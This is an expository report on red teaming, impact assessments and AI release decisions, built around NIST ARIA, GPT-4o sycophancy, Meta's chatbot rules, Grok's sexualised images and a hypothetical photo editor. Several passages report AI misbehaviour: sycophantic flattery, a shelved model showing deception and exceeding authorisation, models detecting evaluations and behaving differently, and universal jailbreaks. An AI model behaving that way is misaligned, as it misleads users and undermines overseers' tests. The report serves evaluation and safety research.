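The open round was part of the pilot of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a NIST programme. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot. NIST used three harmless tasks as substitutes for more serious risks. Revealing the end of a television series stands in for leaking private or dangerous information. A meal planner that ignores an allergy represents the risks of personalised output, including bias, and a travel planner that invents a landmark represents confabulation.

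NIST tested applications with a fixed set of prompts, with red teamers and with field testers, who used the applications for ordinary purposes. Annotators then assessed 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It gives three examples:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
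|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, but within each row the results differ by test method. The travel planner looked almost faultless on fixed prompts but did worse when people attacked it. The television guide did worst with ordinary users, and the meal planner did worst on fixed prompts. A developer that used only one method could have reached the wrong conclusion about any of these applications.

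The scores are still weak evidence. The fixed set for the television guide had only three prompts. Each of the field testers' questionnaire scores for the guide could have come from one person's answers, so very few people may have contributed to them. Annotators also had difficulty judging whether a safeguard had failed, choosing "unable to determine" in 111 of 964 uncalibrated judgements. They said a safeguard had failed in 29% of the clear answers, compared with 18% in a smaller set of calibrated judgements.

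Because the table compares methods rather than people, it supports the Profile's advice to combine several kinds of testing but not the claim that a more varied red team does better. NIST could test that claim by giving the same application to several teams of equal size and skill, some varied and some not, and counting the failures that only one kind of team found.

ARIA is still active, and in September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for evaluations in the style of the pilot. NIST is also developing other approaches. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a platform unveiled in July will grade models on exclusive data. This sounds closer to a benchmark than to field testing. NIST also took comments until October 6 on TEVV-Athlon, a draft evaluation framework, and invited responses from people who use evaluation reports as well as those who carry out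 evaluations (NIST, 2026).

### Letting the public write the rules

Red teamers can show that a system fails, but they usually have no say in what it should do instead. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) gave members of the public more influence. They used constitutional AI, which trains a language model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic had previously written its own constitution.

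*C3AI* (2025) summarises how the researchers asked members of the public for guidelines on how an AI system should behave and had them vote on the suggestions. The researchers selected guidelines according to the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on these principles. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this model performed as well as or better than the one trained on the company's constitution.

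This is the clearest evidence that outsiders' views can change a system, since their votes helped determine what the model learned, but it is weaker evidence that the variety of voters mattered. The experiment compared a public constitution with a company's, so the number of people, the voting procedure and the wording of the principles differed along with the variety of people. A thousand people with similar backgrounds might have produced much the same principles.

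The researchers also kept considerable influence over the result. Four of them turned the public's statements into principles, and a small change in wording can matter. A photo editor that follows "don't sexualise people without their consent" would behave differently from one that follows "avoid sexual content". *C3AI* adds that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained in this way follows any particular principle. A principle could therefore win the vote and keep its meaning when reworded, but still have little effect on the model's replies.

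Voting has another drawback for people like Mara, whose colleague used Pellam's editor to put her in underwear. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the process amounts to majority rule. If most of Pellam's users want to try on clothes in their own photographs, they might vote down a ban on clothing edits, outvoting the few people who have been victims of them. Pellam could let users vote on matters of taste, such as how strongly to smooth skin, and have people who have experienced the harm help set the rules on sexual images.

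### Consultation without power

A company can consult a very diverse group without benefiting its members. They may work unpaid, arrive when the product is nearly finished and have no influence over the outcome, while the company gets free research and good publicity. People also do some of this work on their own initiative. Singh and colleagues describe how users made AI safety a public concern by documenting harmful output on social media.

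Testers may have little control over what happens to their findings. In the Arlington exercise, they reportedly found 139 ways to break the systems but couldn't ensure that the public would read about them. In Singapore, the findings were at least useful for building new benchmarks, according to Kennedy and colleagues. But a benchmark only changes how people test a model, and the developer still decides whether to fix it.

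All of these faults can be avoided. Weidinger and colleagues paid people for their time, at rates that met local living-wage standards, so nobody had a financial reason to rush. Huang and colleagues involved the public before they trained the model and used the votes to choose its principles. This gave the public real influence, but only because the researchers chose to respect the votes, and a company could hold the same vote and ignore the result.

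A contract would give participants more control. Before it designs the photo editor, Pellam could pay eight people, including victims of image abuse and staff from support organisations, to write the rules for editing bodies and clothes. The contract could require Pellam to get their written agreement before loosening any of those rules. They might be too cautious and block harmless uses, such as a woman seeing herself in a different dress. Pellam would also find it harder to meet its launch date, which is probably why a company would rather hold a focus group.

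## How findings reach the release decision

Testers and members of the public can report a problem, but someone inside the company has to decide what to do about it. Pellam's red-team log entry about the nude image of a test subject has no effect until somebody rates it, chooses a remedy, checks that the remedy works and takes responsibility for the launch.

### From a log entry to a signature

The person who rates the finding should first repeat the request on the current version of the editor, because engineers may already have closed the gap. If the request still works, she grades the finding's severity. Pellam puts every sexual image of a real person in the top grade, however hard the attack was, and an executive who can stop the launch sees everything in that grade. The rater also combines duplicates. If six testers found the same gap, engineers need only one entry, but it should mention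 all six reports, since the gap is probably easy to find.

Engineers then work out why the request succeeded. For example, the filter on finished images might recognise nudity in full-length pictures but often miss it in close crops. The cause matters because each remedy changes a different part of the system or how it is used.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | A harmful tendency, across many wordings at once | Requests unlike the training examples. It may also introduce new faults |
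| Filter | Content that a program can recognise in the request or the result | Harm that depends on facts outside the picture, such as consent |
| Product change, such as removing clothing edits | Every request that needs the removed function | Harm through the functions that remain |
| Age or access limit | Harm to the people it keeps out, and some of the volume | What the remaining users do to others |
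| Staged release | The scale of a failure nobody foresaw | Harm to people affected during the early stages, and failures too rare for a small trial |
| Cancellation | All harm from this release | Harm from similar products elsewhere. It also removes the benefits |

An age limit wouldn't stop the man who wants to undress his colleague in a picture, because he is an adult. Pellam could retrain the filter on close crops, which would address the cause, and refuse all clothing edits until the new filter passes its retest. This would annoy people who want to change the colour of a tie, but the block would be temporary, and Pellam couldn't retrieve a nude picture once it had reached thirty phones.

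The executive who approves the launch should see the original finding, the remedy, the retest results and an estimate of the remaining harm. NIST suggests keeping a similar record of how feedback affected the release decision (MS-4.2-005). Even a good retest result covers only the attacks tried that week, and the remedy may weaken as users look for ways around it.

### Setting the limit before the result

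Suppose Pellam's executives decide in March that they won't launch if more than one abusive attempt in 1,000 succeeds. In May, ten days before the launch, testers find that four in 1,000 succeed. Someone points out that a rival's editor does worse, and someone else argues that the testers were more persistent than real harassers. Both may be right, but they probably wouldn't have raised these points if the editor had passed. In March, the executives had to discuss how many victims a day they could accept, because without test results they couldn't simply pick a limit that the editor would pass, as they could in May.

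An executive can still overrule the March limit, but she has to change a written rule and explain why. The rule should also specify which measure the limit applies to, because by May Pellam will have a failure rate per attempt, a failure rate per request, a satisfaction score and a count of complaints, and at least one of them will probably look good enough to justify a release.

The number of tests needs fixing in advance too. Pellam would need about 3,000 clean attempts to support a limit of one in 1,000. Suppose it accepts 1,000 clean attempts instead, and the editor's true failure rate is two in 1,000, twice the limit. The chance that it passes is:

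0.998^1000 ≈ 13.5%

If Pellam may repeat the whole test up to five times and keep the best result, the chance of at least one pass is:

1 − 0.865^5 ≈ 52%

The editor would probably pass without any improvement. A genuine repair justifies a new test, but a disappointing result doesn't.

Limits set in advance may be wrong, because the executives choose them in March, when they know little about the editor. The executives can also set limits only for harms they have thought of. So if no limit covers a serious finding, Pellam should by default delay the launch until a named person outside the product team has ruled on it.

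### Testers who felt that something was off

OpenAI faced such a surprise in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

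Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, had experts talk to the model, and gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions. The evaluations generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but they had no launch test for it and hadn't explicitly asked the experts to look for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

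The testers' warning was real but vague. Some worried mainly about the model's tone and style, and OpenAI doesn't claim that anyone identified sycophancy as the problem or say how many testers complained. The account comes only from OpenAI, though it has little reason to invent a warning that it ignored.

The good A/B test results were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because the tests used the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had partly trained the update on. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the tests then record an improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

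The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. That night it quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because the old model still existed and worked, but Pellam will have no earlier version of a new feature to restore.

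OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. This gives the experts' unease more weight, but OpenAI set no numerical threshold, so someone still has to judge when it is strong enough to block a launch.

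### Rules that allowed the harm

At Meta, a harmful reply could have passed review because the written rules allowed it. In August 2025, Reuters described "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document covering Meta's AI assistant and its chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the Reuters article on Global News, the rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

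eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* reports that Meta's 200-page chatbot standards included a section on users who describe themselves as children. One acceptable reply described a child's body as "a work of art". The standards distinguished acceptable replies from ideal ones, so Meta didn't necessarily want its chatbots to talk this way. But if a tester posed as a 13-year-old and received a romantic reply, a reviewer applying the standards could have closed the case as acceptable, and the failure rate would not have risen.

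Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children.

US senator Markey noted in a letter to Meta that the company had called the inclusion of the rule an error. He found its inclusion inexplicable and repeated an earlier call to keep minors away from Meta's chatbots altogether. Meta's explanation is possible, because people who approve 200 pages may not study every example, but that would make their approval nearly worthless. Otherwise, several departments read the passage and accepted it. Pellam could reduce this risk by having approvers sign the rules on children and sexual content separately.

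Markey's remedy would work even if Meta's rules were bad, as long as the company could tell who was a minor. Changing the rules requires no age check, but it improves the chatbots' behaviour only if Meta also retrains them or filters their output to match the new rules.

### Millions of pictures in eleven days

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now called SpaceXAI), has a public account on the social network X. From late December 2025, users could ask the account to alter photographs of real people, and it posted the results publicly. Requests surged on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted over 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

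Nobody examined all the images Grok generated. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made separate estimates, and AI Forensics analysed another collection in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* repeats the campaign group's figures.

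| Analysis | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | Sexual images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million out of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, from December 29 to January 8 | Anyone in a sexual pose, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million out of 4.6 million |
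| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The definitions differ enough to explain much of the gap. All three analyses used AI models to sort the images, though the New York Times also checked a selection by hand. A user's edit of his own beach photo could also qualify, so none of the results is a count of people undressed without their consent.

The estimate for children is less certain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. Chance variation in the sample alone means the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and it is often hard to judge age from a picture. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) presents 23,000 as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images, but the figure is an extrapolation, and some of the images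 may be legal. Even a total well below this range would mean thousands of sexualised images of children.

The company's first responses were confused. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that a post from the Grok account admitted "lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot writes that account's posts, so this may not have been a considered company statement. According to TechSpot, an X spokesperson put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Such a threat can deter some people, but any punishment comes only after the image exists.

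X then tried several of the remedies in Pellam's table. On January 8 it restricted image creation on X to paying users (Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* gives January 9). The number of images fell sharply, but paying users could still make them. On January 14 X announced a ban on edits that show real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still allowed sexual content.

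Neither restriction removed pictures that Grok had already posted. On January 15, 29 of the 101 images of children in the sample were still public, according to Holyrood. Reuters also found that Grok kept producing sexualised images even when users explicitly said that the people in them had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). The company has since added restrictions to the standalone service. In October 2026 the UK media regulator Ofcom reported that the new restrictions cover images of real people in revealing clothes and, for users in the UK, pornography in general.

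### What X had to assess before launch

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require very large online platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the risks that their services create (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The Act covers broad categories of risk, so it can apply to an undressing function that didn't exist when the law entered into force in 2022.

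On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation also covers whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before it deployed functions with a "critical impact" on its risk profile. If X failed in these duties, it would have infringed Articles 34(1), 34(2), 35(1) and 42(2) of the Digital Services Act, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026).

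With a duty to report before launch, a regulator can establish a breach by showing that X didn't send the report in time, without having to settle how many images were harmful. X could still argue that Grok's functions had no critical impact, although the January images make that hard to argue.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included all three Grok variants because each is either part of its own service or a related system. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as low-risk because X had controls in place. Across the reports, X also treated child protection mainly as a matter of checking ages and limiting minors' access, which does not protect a child whose photograph an adult uploads.

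According to internal documents reported by the Washington Post, which Vergnolle also cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The company had reason to expect sexual requests because it had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for explicit content in August 2025. Her evidence strongly suggests that X left Grok out of its formal risk process, but it doesn't show whether engineers tested the editing feature informally or what they told their managers.

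The Commission can fine X up to 6% of its global annual turnover and, after repeated violations, block it in the EU, according to DW. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of transparency rules that were unrelated to Grok. By December 2026, it had fined only three companies under the Act, inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports. Critics call the Commission hesitant, and it replies that its decisions must hold up in court. Vergnolle still treated the Grok case as undecided on December 3, 2026.

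The UK investigation was also unfinished in October. Ofcom had gathered evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X handled those reports, but had not yet issued a provisional view. That month it also began investigating whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants before launching it.

The Digital Services Act applies to Grok inside X but may not cover a standalone "nudification" app, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. A ban that began to apply under the EU's AI Act on December 2, 2026 closes part of this gap. It covers systems that companies sell for making such images and systems that they put on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent this use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*.

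If Pellam sold its editor in the EU, it could therefore break the law without intending to produce any nude images. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The Commission's guidelines on the bans are still a draft, open for comment until January 8, 2027. Pellam's red-team log and retest results would be its best evidence that its measures were reasonable, but a log full of serious, unfixed findings would be evidence against it.

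### When a finding stops a launch

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed. Its internal tests had raised concerns about deception and about the model exceeding what it was authorised to do. These aren't content risks, but the decision shows that a developer's own findings can stop a planned launch. Feffer and colleagues had found no such decision in the six red-teaming exercises they studied.

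The cancellation also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. That promise may have led to the decision, or OpenAI may have judged the problem serious enough to cancel under any policy. Because the model was never released, nobody can measure how much harm the cancellation prevented.

Tests failed to detect the problem in only one of the three content cases, the GPT-4o update, and even there OpenAI gave favourable user reactions more weight than the experts' unease. Meta's rules allowed the harmful behaviour, so more testing against those rules would have changed little. Simple text requests were enough to get Grok to undress someone in an image, so a competent tester who tried it would probably have succeeded within minutes. Either nobody tested for this adequately, or somebody knew the result and launched anyway.

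In all three cases, the company changed course only after its users, journalists or regulators objected. OpenAI was the quickest, perhaps because it spotted the problem through its own monitoring within two days and had an older version ready. Pellam could prepare in the same way by deciding before launch which signals would lead it to switch off photo editing, and by authorizing the person on weekend duty to do so.

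## Whether these practices reduce harm

If Pellam's testers find a way to undress people with the photo editor and its engineers close the gap, the editor is better than before. The number of victims may still rise, because abusers can find another way in, arrive in larger numbers or switch to another program. Whether red teaming and impact assessments "work" therefore depends on which of these claims somebody is making, and each is harder to establish than the one above it:

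1. Testing finds flaws.
2. Fixes lower the failure rate on the same tests.
3. Fixes hold against new attempts.
4. The system produces less harmful output in real use.
5. Fewer people suffer harm.

A developer's own test records can support claims about flaws and failure rates. To show that a fix lasts, someone has to test it with new attacks. Claims about real use require data from live traffic, and claims about harm require information on people who may never have used the system.

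### Finding flaws

There is strong evidence that testing finds flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. To test safeguards, its experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a system to comply with a range of forbidden requests. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they found one in every system they tested this way. The jailbroken systems answered forbidden requests almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. The institute published these results in December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025), so they don't cover the newest systems.

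When every system fails a test, customers can't use the result to judge which one is safer, so the institute also measures how long its experts need to make each system fail. The result doesn't show that cheaper methods would have missed the same flaws either. Showing that would require running a benchmark and a red team on the same system and comparing what each one missed.

### The same tests after a repair

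Suppose Pellam's testers succeed in 40 of 1,000 attempts before a repair and 4 of 1,000 after it. If they reran all 1,000 attempts, the drop from 4% to 0.4% is far too large to be due to chance.

It is tempting to rerun only the attacks that worked, and that can make a useless repair look excellent. Suppose the 1,000 attempts were all different requests, and each had a 4% chance of working on any given try. About 40 would work. If the engineers then did nothing and the testers tried those 40 requests once more, one or two would work:

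40 × 0.04 = 1.6

Pellam could report that the failure rate on known attacks had fallen from 100% to 4% even if nobody had changed the editor. This apparent improvement would be regression to the mean. To account for it, Pellam can run the same attacks on the old and new versions in the same week, with the same judge, and attribute only the difference in failure rates to the repair.

Published figures rarely allow a clean comparison. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-5.1 but 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on its attacks. The training very probably helped, but the figures don't show how much, because they come from different sets of attacks and the two models also differ in other ways. OpenAI would have to run both models on both sets of attacks to separate the effect of the training from the rest.

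A model may also do better on a test because it detects that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for models that deliberately underperformed. It found none, but in a few cases models detected the evaluation and behaved differently. Even a small effect like this would matter for a company that relies on a drop from 0.4% to 0.1%.

### How long safeguards last

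The institute's best sign of progress comes from tests of two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes and a publicly known technique to get the earlier system to answer requests about misusing biology. They had to invent a technique and spend more than seven hours to do the same with the later system, which the institute counts as roughly 40 times the effort. It expects a novice would take far longer.

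This comparison covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas, so it shows what developers can achieve more than what they usually do. The institute found that the same model could be much easier to attack on other subjects. Some recent systems still failed against basic, widely available techniques, and some answered certain malicious requests even when no such technique was used. However, a model that complies with a malicious request does not necessarily give a dangerous answer.

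More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a developer puts into building and testing them. Pellam therefore shouldn't expect next year's image model to be better at refusing abusive edits just because it generates better images.

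Its task may also be harder than the biological one. The institute observes that developers can more easily defend a category with few innocent uses, and many more people have an innocent reason to change their own clothes in a photo than to ask for help with a biological weapon. The institute also mainly tests language models, so its figures in hours don't apply to a photo editor.

A safeguard's durability depends on how long it takes to break and how quickly the company repairs it. Pellam should record both for its editor, because one person can spend seven hours finding a trick and then post it for everybody. Suppose a new trick works half the time and abusers use it in 200 of Pellam's 1,000 daily abusive attempts. The trick then produces 100 abusive images a day, which adds up to 200 if Pellam closes the gap in two days and 3,000 if it takes a month.

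### Grok after the restrictions

Grok's live output can be roughly compared before and after X restricted the chatbot in January 2026, because outsiders could see the pictures it posted publicly. The figures from before the restrictions are fairly detailed. CCDH's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives an average of 190 sexualised images a minute over 11 days. AI Forensics judged that about 2% of Grok's images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger and that 6% involved public figures, according to The Independent's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X thanks to Musk’s Grok*.

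Much less data is available from afterwards. *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (Gold, 2026) quotes an AI Forensics spokesperson as saying that bikini-like images on X had "seemingly decreased". Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, observed that Grok answered fewer image requests, even from paying users. Sometimes it described a scene in words or made a tamer or more generic picture than the user had asked for. Both groups also reported inconsistencies. Harmful output on X therefore probably fell, but neither group quantified the decrease. A second random sample, drawn and sorted exactly like the first, would have done so.

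Outsiders also saw only part of what Grok produced. AI Forensics found that Grok treated requests for pornography differently in public posts on X and in private chats on Grok.com. In June 2026, WIRED reporters checked hundreds of public Grok.com links and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos made without consent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The pictures disappeared after WIRED asked about them. The site hid creation dates and kept users' pictures private by default, so nobody outside the company could tell how often Grok made such images or whether the number was falling.

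Only the developer can count private output, so it is unclear who would check the count. If Pellam announced that abusive edits had fallen by 90%, a reader would need to know who chose the sample, who labelled it, and whether the filter that blocks images was also used to count the ones it missed. If so, the count would leave out any kind of abusive image the filter can't recognise.

X's case is also evidence about the effect of restrictions. X introduced them after a public outcry, so any improvement came from the restrictions and perhaps from the outcry. A red team could have recommended the same restrictions before launch, but the case doesn't show that red teaming reduces harmful output.

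### Forty images become eighty

Pellam's own count could rise even though its safeguard works. Suppose it repairs the editor so that the success rate of abusive attempts falls from 4% to 0.4%, and that the editor then becomes popular and daily attempts rise from 1,000 to 20,000:

| | Abusive attempts a day | Success rate | Abusive images a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
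| After the repair | 20,000 | 0.4% | 80 |
| If Pellam had not made the repair | 20,000 | 4% | 800 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that abusive images had doubled since the repair, even though the repair prevents 720 a day. The bottom row is the right comparison for judging the repair, but 80 people are still harmed each day, and Pellam has to decide whether that is acceptable.

Nobody can observe the bottom row, and the 720 rests on an assumption about behaviour. Perhaps Pellam has no new abusers at all. Before the repair, 1,000 people a day tried once each. Now the same 1,000 people keep trying, up to 20 times each, because the editor refuses them and they have learned that persistence can pay. That would also produce nearly 20,000 attempts. If each person stops after one success and the tries are independent, the number who succeed is:

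With the repair: 1,000 × (1 − 0.996^20) ≈ 77

Without it: 1,000 × (1 − 0.96^20) ≈ 558

The repair would then prevent about 480 images a day. But if these people would have tried only once with the old editor, it would have produced only 40 images, and the repair would have made matters worse. That is rather unlikely, since most of them would have to become more determined when the editor refuses them. Pellam can check by counting abusive users as well as attempts. It can also limit the damage by suspending accounts after a few refusals, which would prevent most of the 20 tries.

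### What the hotlines count

The most detailed recent figures on harm to people concern AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity, finds such material online and gets it removed. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports from companies and the public through its CyberTipline. Both organisations describe a growing problem, but the growth rate they report depends greatly on what they count.

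In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). That was 14% more than in 2024, as IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports. Reports containing such material rose by 154% in the same year, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Subtracting the videos from the totals gives a third trend, which goes the other way:

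| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| AI still images | about 7,030 | about 4,590 | Down 35% |

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The apparent improvement in still images by the end of 2025 may have occurred only because offenders were switching to video, or because analysts happened to find fewer large collections of stills, and not because safeguards on image generators were working.

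The IWF's figures for images also don't measure how many children were harmed. Reports from children come closer. Report Remove, a service for children who want sexual images of themselves blocked, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about pictures that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these pictures may have been made with ordinary editing programs instead of AI. Reports may also have risen partly because more children had heard of the service.

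NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. In May 2026, its *Generative AI (GAI)* page gave a figure of 1.5 million for 2025, but by August NCMEC had replaced this with "more than 400,000". The revision reduced the increase over 2024 from about 22-fold to about sixfold, although what had happened to children was unchanged. The new figure excludes 1.1 million reports from Amazon AI Services, which had detected possible abuse images in data for training AI. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains that these reports contained no information that could help to find an offender or a victim. About 182,000 of the remaining reports involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

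### Why the totals can't settle the question

Changes in reporting can affect the number of reports more than changes in abuse do. The REPORT Act, a 2024 US law, required companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, and reports of trafficking rose by 323% in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise to this requirement and considers the higher figure more realistic. Just over 300 companies sent reports that year, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of the total, so one company adopting a new scanner can change the national figures.

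Counts of AI-generated files also depend on labelling. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000. Specialists miss some too, and the IWF says its analysts often recognise a picture as synthetic only because they know the victim it depicts. As generators improve, more of their output may be mistaken for photographs and left out of the AI count.

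A good safeguard can even increase the number of reports. NCMEC's total for 2025 includes more than 30,000 reports of users who tried to generate abuse material by uploading a file and typing a request. If Pellam's editor blocked such an attempt and Pellam reported the user, as it should, the total would rise by one, whereas a competitor that didn't look for such attempts would add nothing to it.

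Use of generative AI is also growing, and the totals combine images from products with careful safeguards and from models with none. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to the UK AI Security Institute, users can cheaply remove these models' trained refusals and disable their other protections, and developers can't repair copies that people already have. Even if every commercial image generator became perfectly safe, the IWF could still find more AI abuse images the next year. A change in the totals therefore doesn't prove that red teaming works or fails. Databases of AI incidents are limited in a similar way, because they include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

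For some kinds of content, researchers can measure effects on people directly. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed nearly 2,500 UK voters and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. It then ran an experiment in which some people researched political issues with a chatbot and others searched the internet. Afterwards, both groups believed more accurate information and less misinformation, and the changes were almost identical in the two groups. The institute acknowledges that other studies have found more worrying effects. The experiment did not test any particular safeguard, but researchers could use the same design to compare a chatbot before and after a fix. They could not ethically run such an experiment with intimate images, because the people at risk would not be the ones volunteering.

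### Assessments that the law requires

An impact assessment reduces harm only if a company writes it, changes something because of it, and the change works. Evidence about compliance shows only whether the company wrote the assessment.

Canada makes compliance unusually easy to check, because federal departments must publish their completed questionnaires. An outsider could list the automated systems a department uses and see which have a published questionnaire. That would show whether departments follow the rule, but not whether fewer people wrongly lose a benefit. To find that out, a researcher could compare the share of decisions overturned on appeal before and after an assessment. Pellam has no appeals to compare, since people in edited photographs receive no decision and may never hear of the picture. Unlike a department, which answers to the government that wrote the rule, Pellam answers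 to its owners.

None of X's three annual risk reports in the EU assessed Grok, so the existence of a report can be poor evidence that a company has examined the relevant risks. A study that only counted reports would have given X the top score for each of those years.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to commission a bias audit and publish a summary. Counting the published summaries would provide some evidence about enforcement and employers' incentives. Those lessons could also apply to Pellam, especially if companies can decide for themselves that a law doesn't cover them. The audits themselves are less applicable, because an auditor of a hiring tool can use the employer's list of applicants to compare how often men and women pass the screening, whereas Pellam has no list of the people whose photographs strangers might upload.

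Environmental impact assessments have a much longer history and offer a useful model for study. Years after a company builds a dam, researchers can compare the predicted damage to the river with the actual damage. Pellam can do the same with its estimate of 4 abusive images a day. When it looked into Mara's complaint, it found that the actual number was closer to 100. Such comparisons show a company how far to trust its forecasts. The method works less well for Pellam because its editor, unlike a dam, changes every few weeks, and its users adapt.

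NIST's Framework would be harder to evaluate than any of these laws, because companies can choose which subcategories to apply. A study comparing adopters with non-adopters would group a company that consults abuse victims every month with one that only mentions the Framework on its website. Adopters may also be larger, more cautious or better funded, and any of these differences could explain a lower rate of harm. Researchers would learn more from studying a single specific practice, such as a complaints form that works without an account.

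### Refused beach photos

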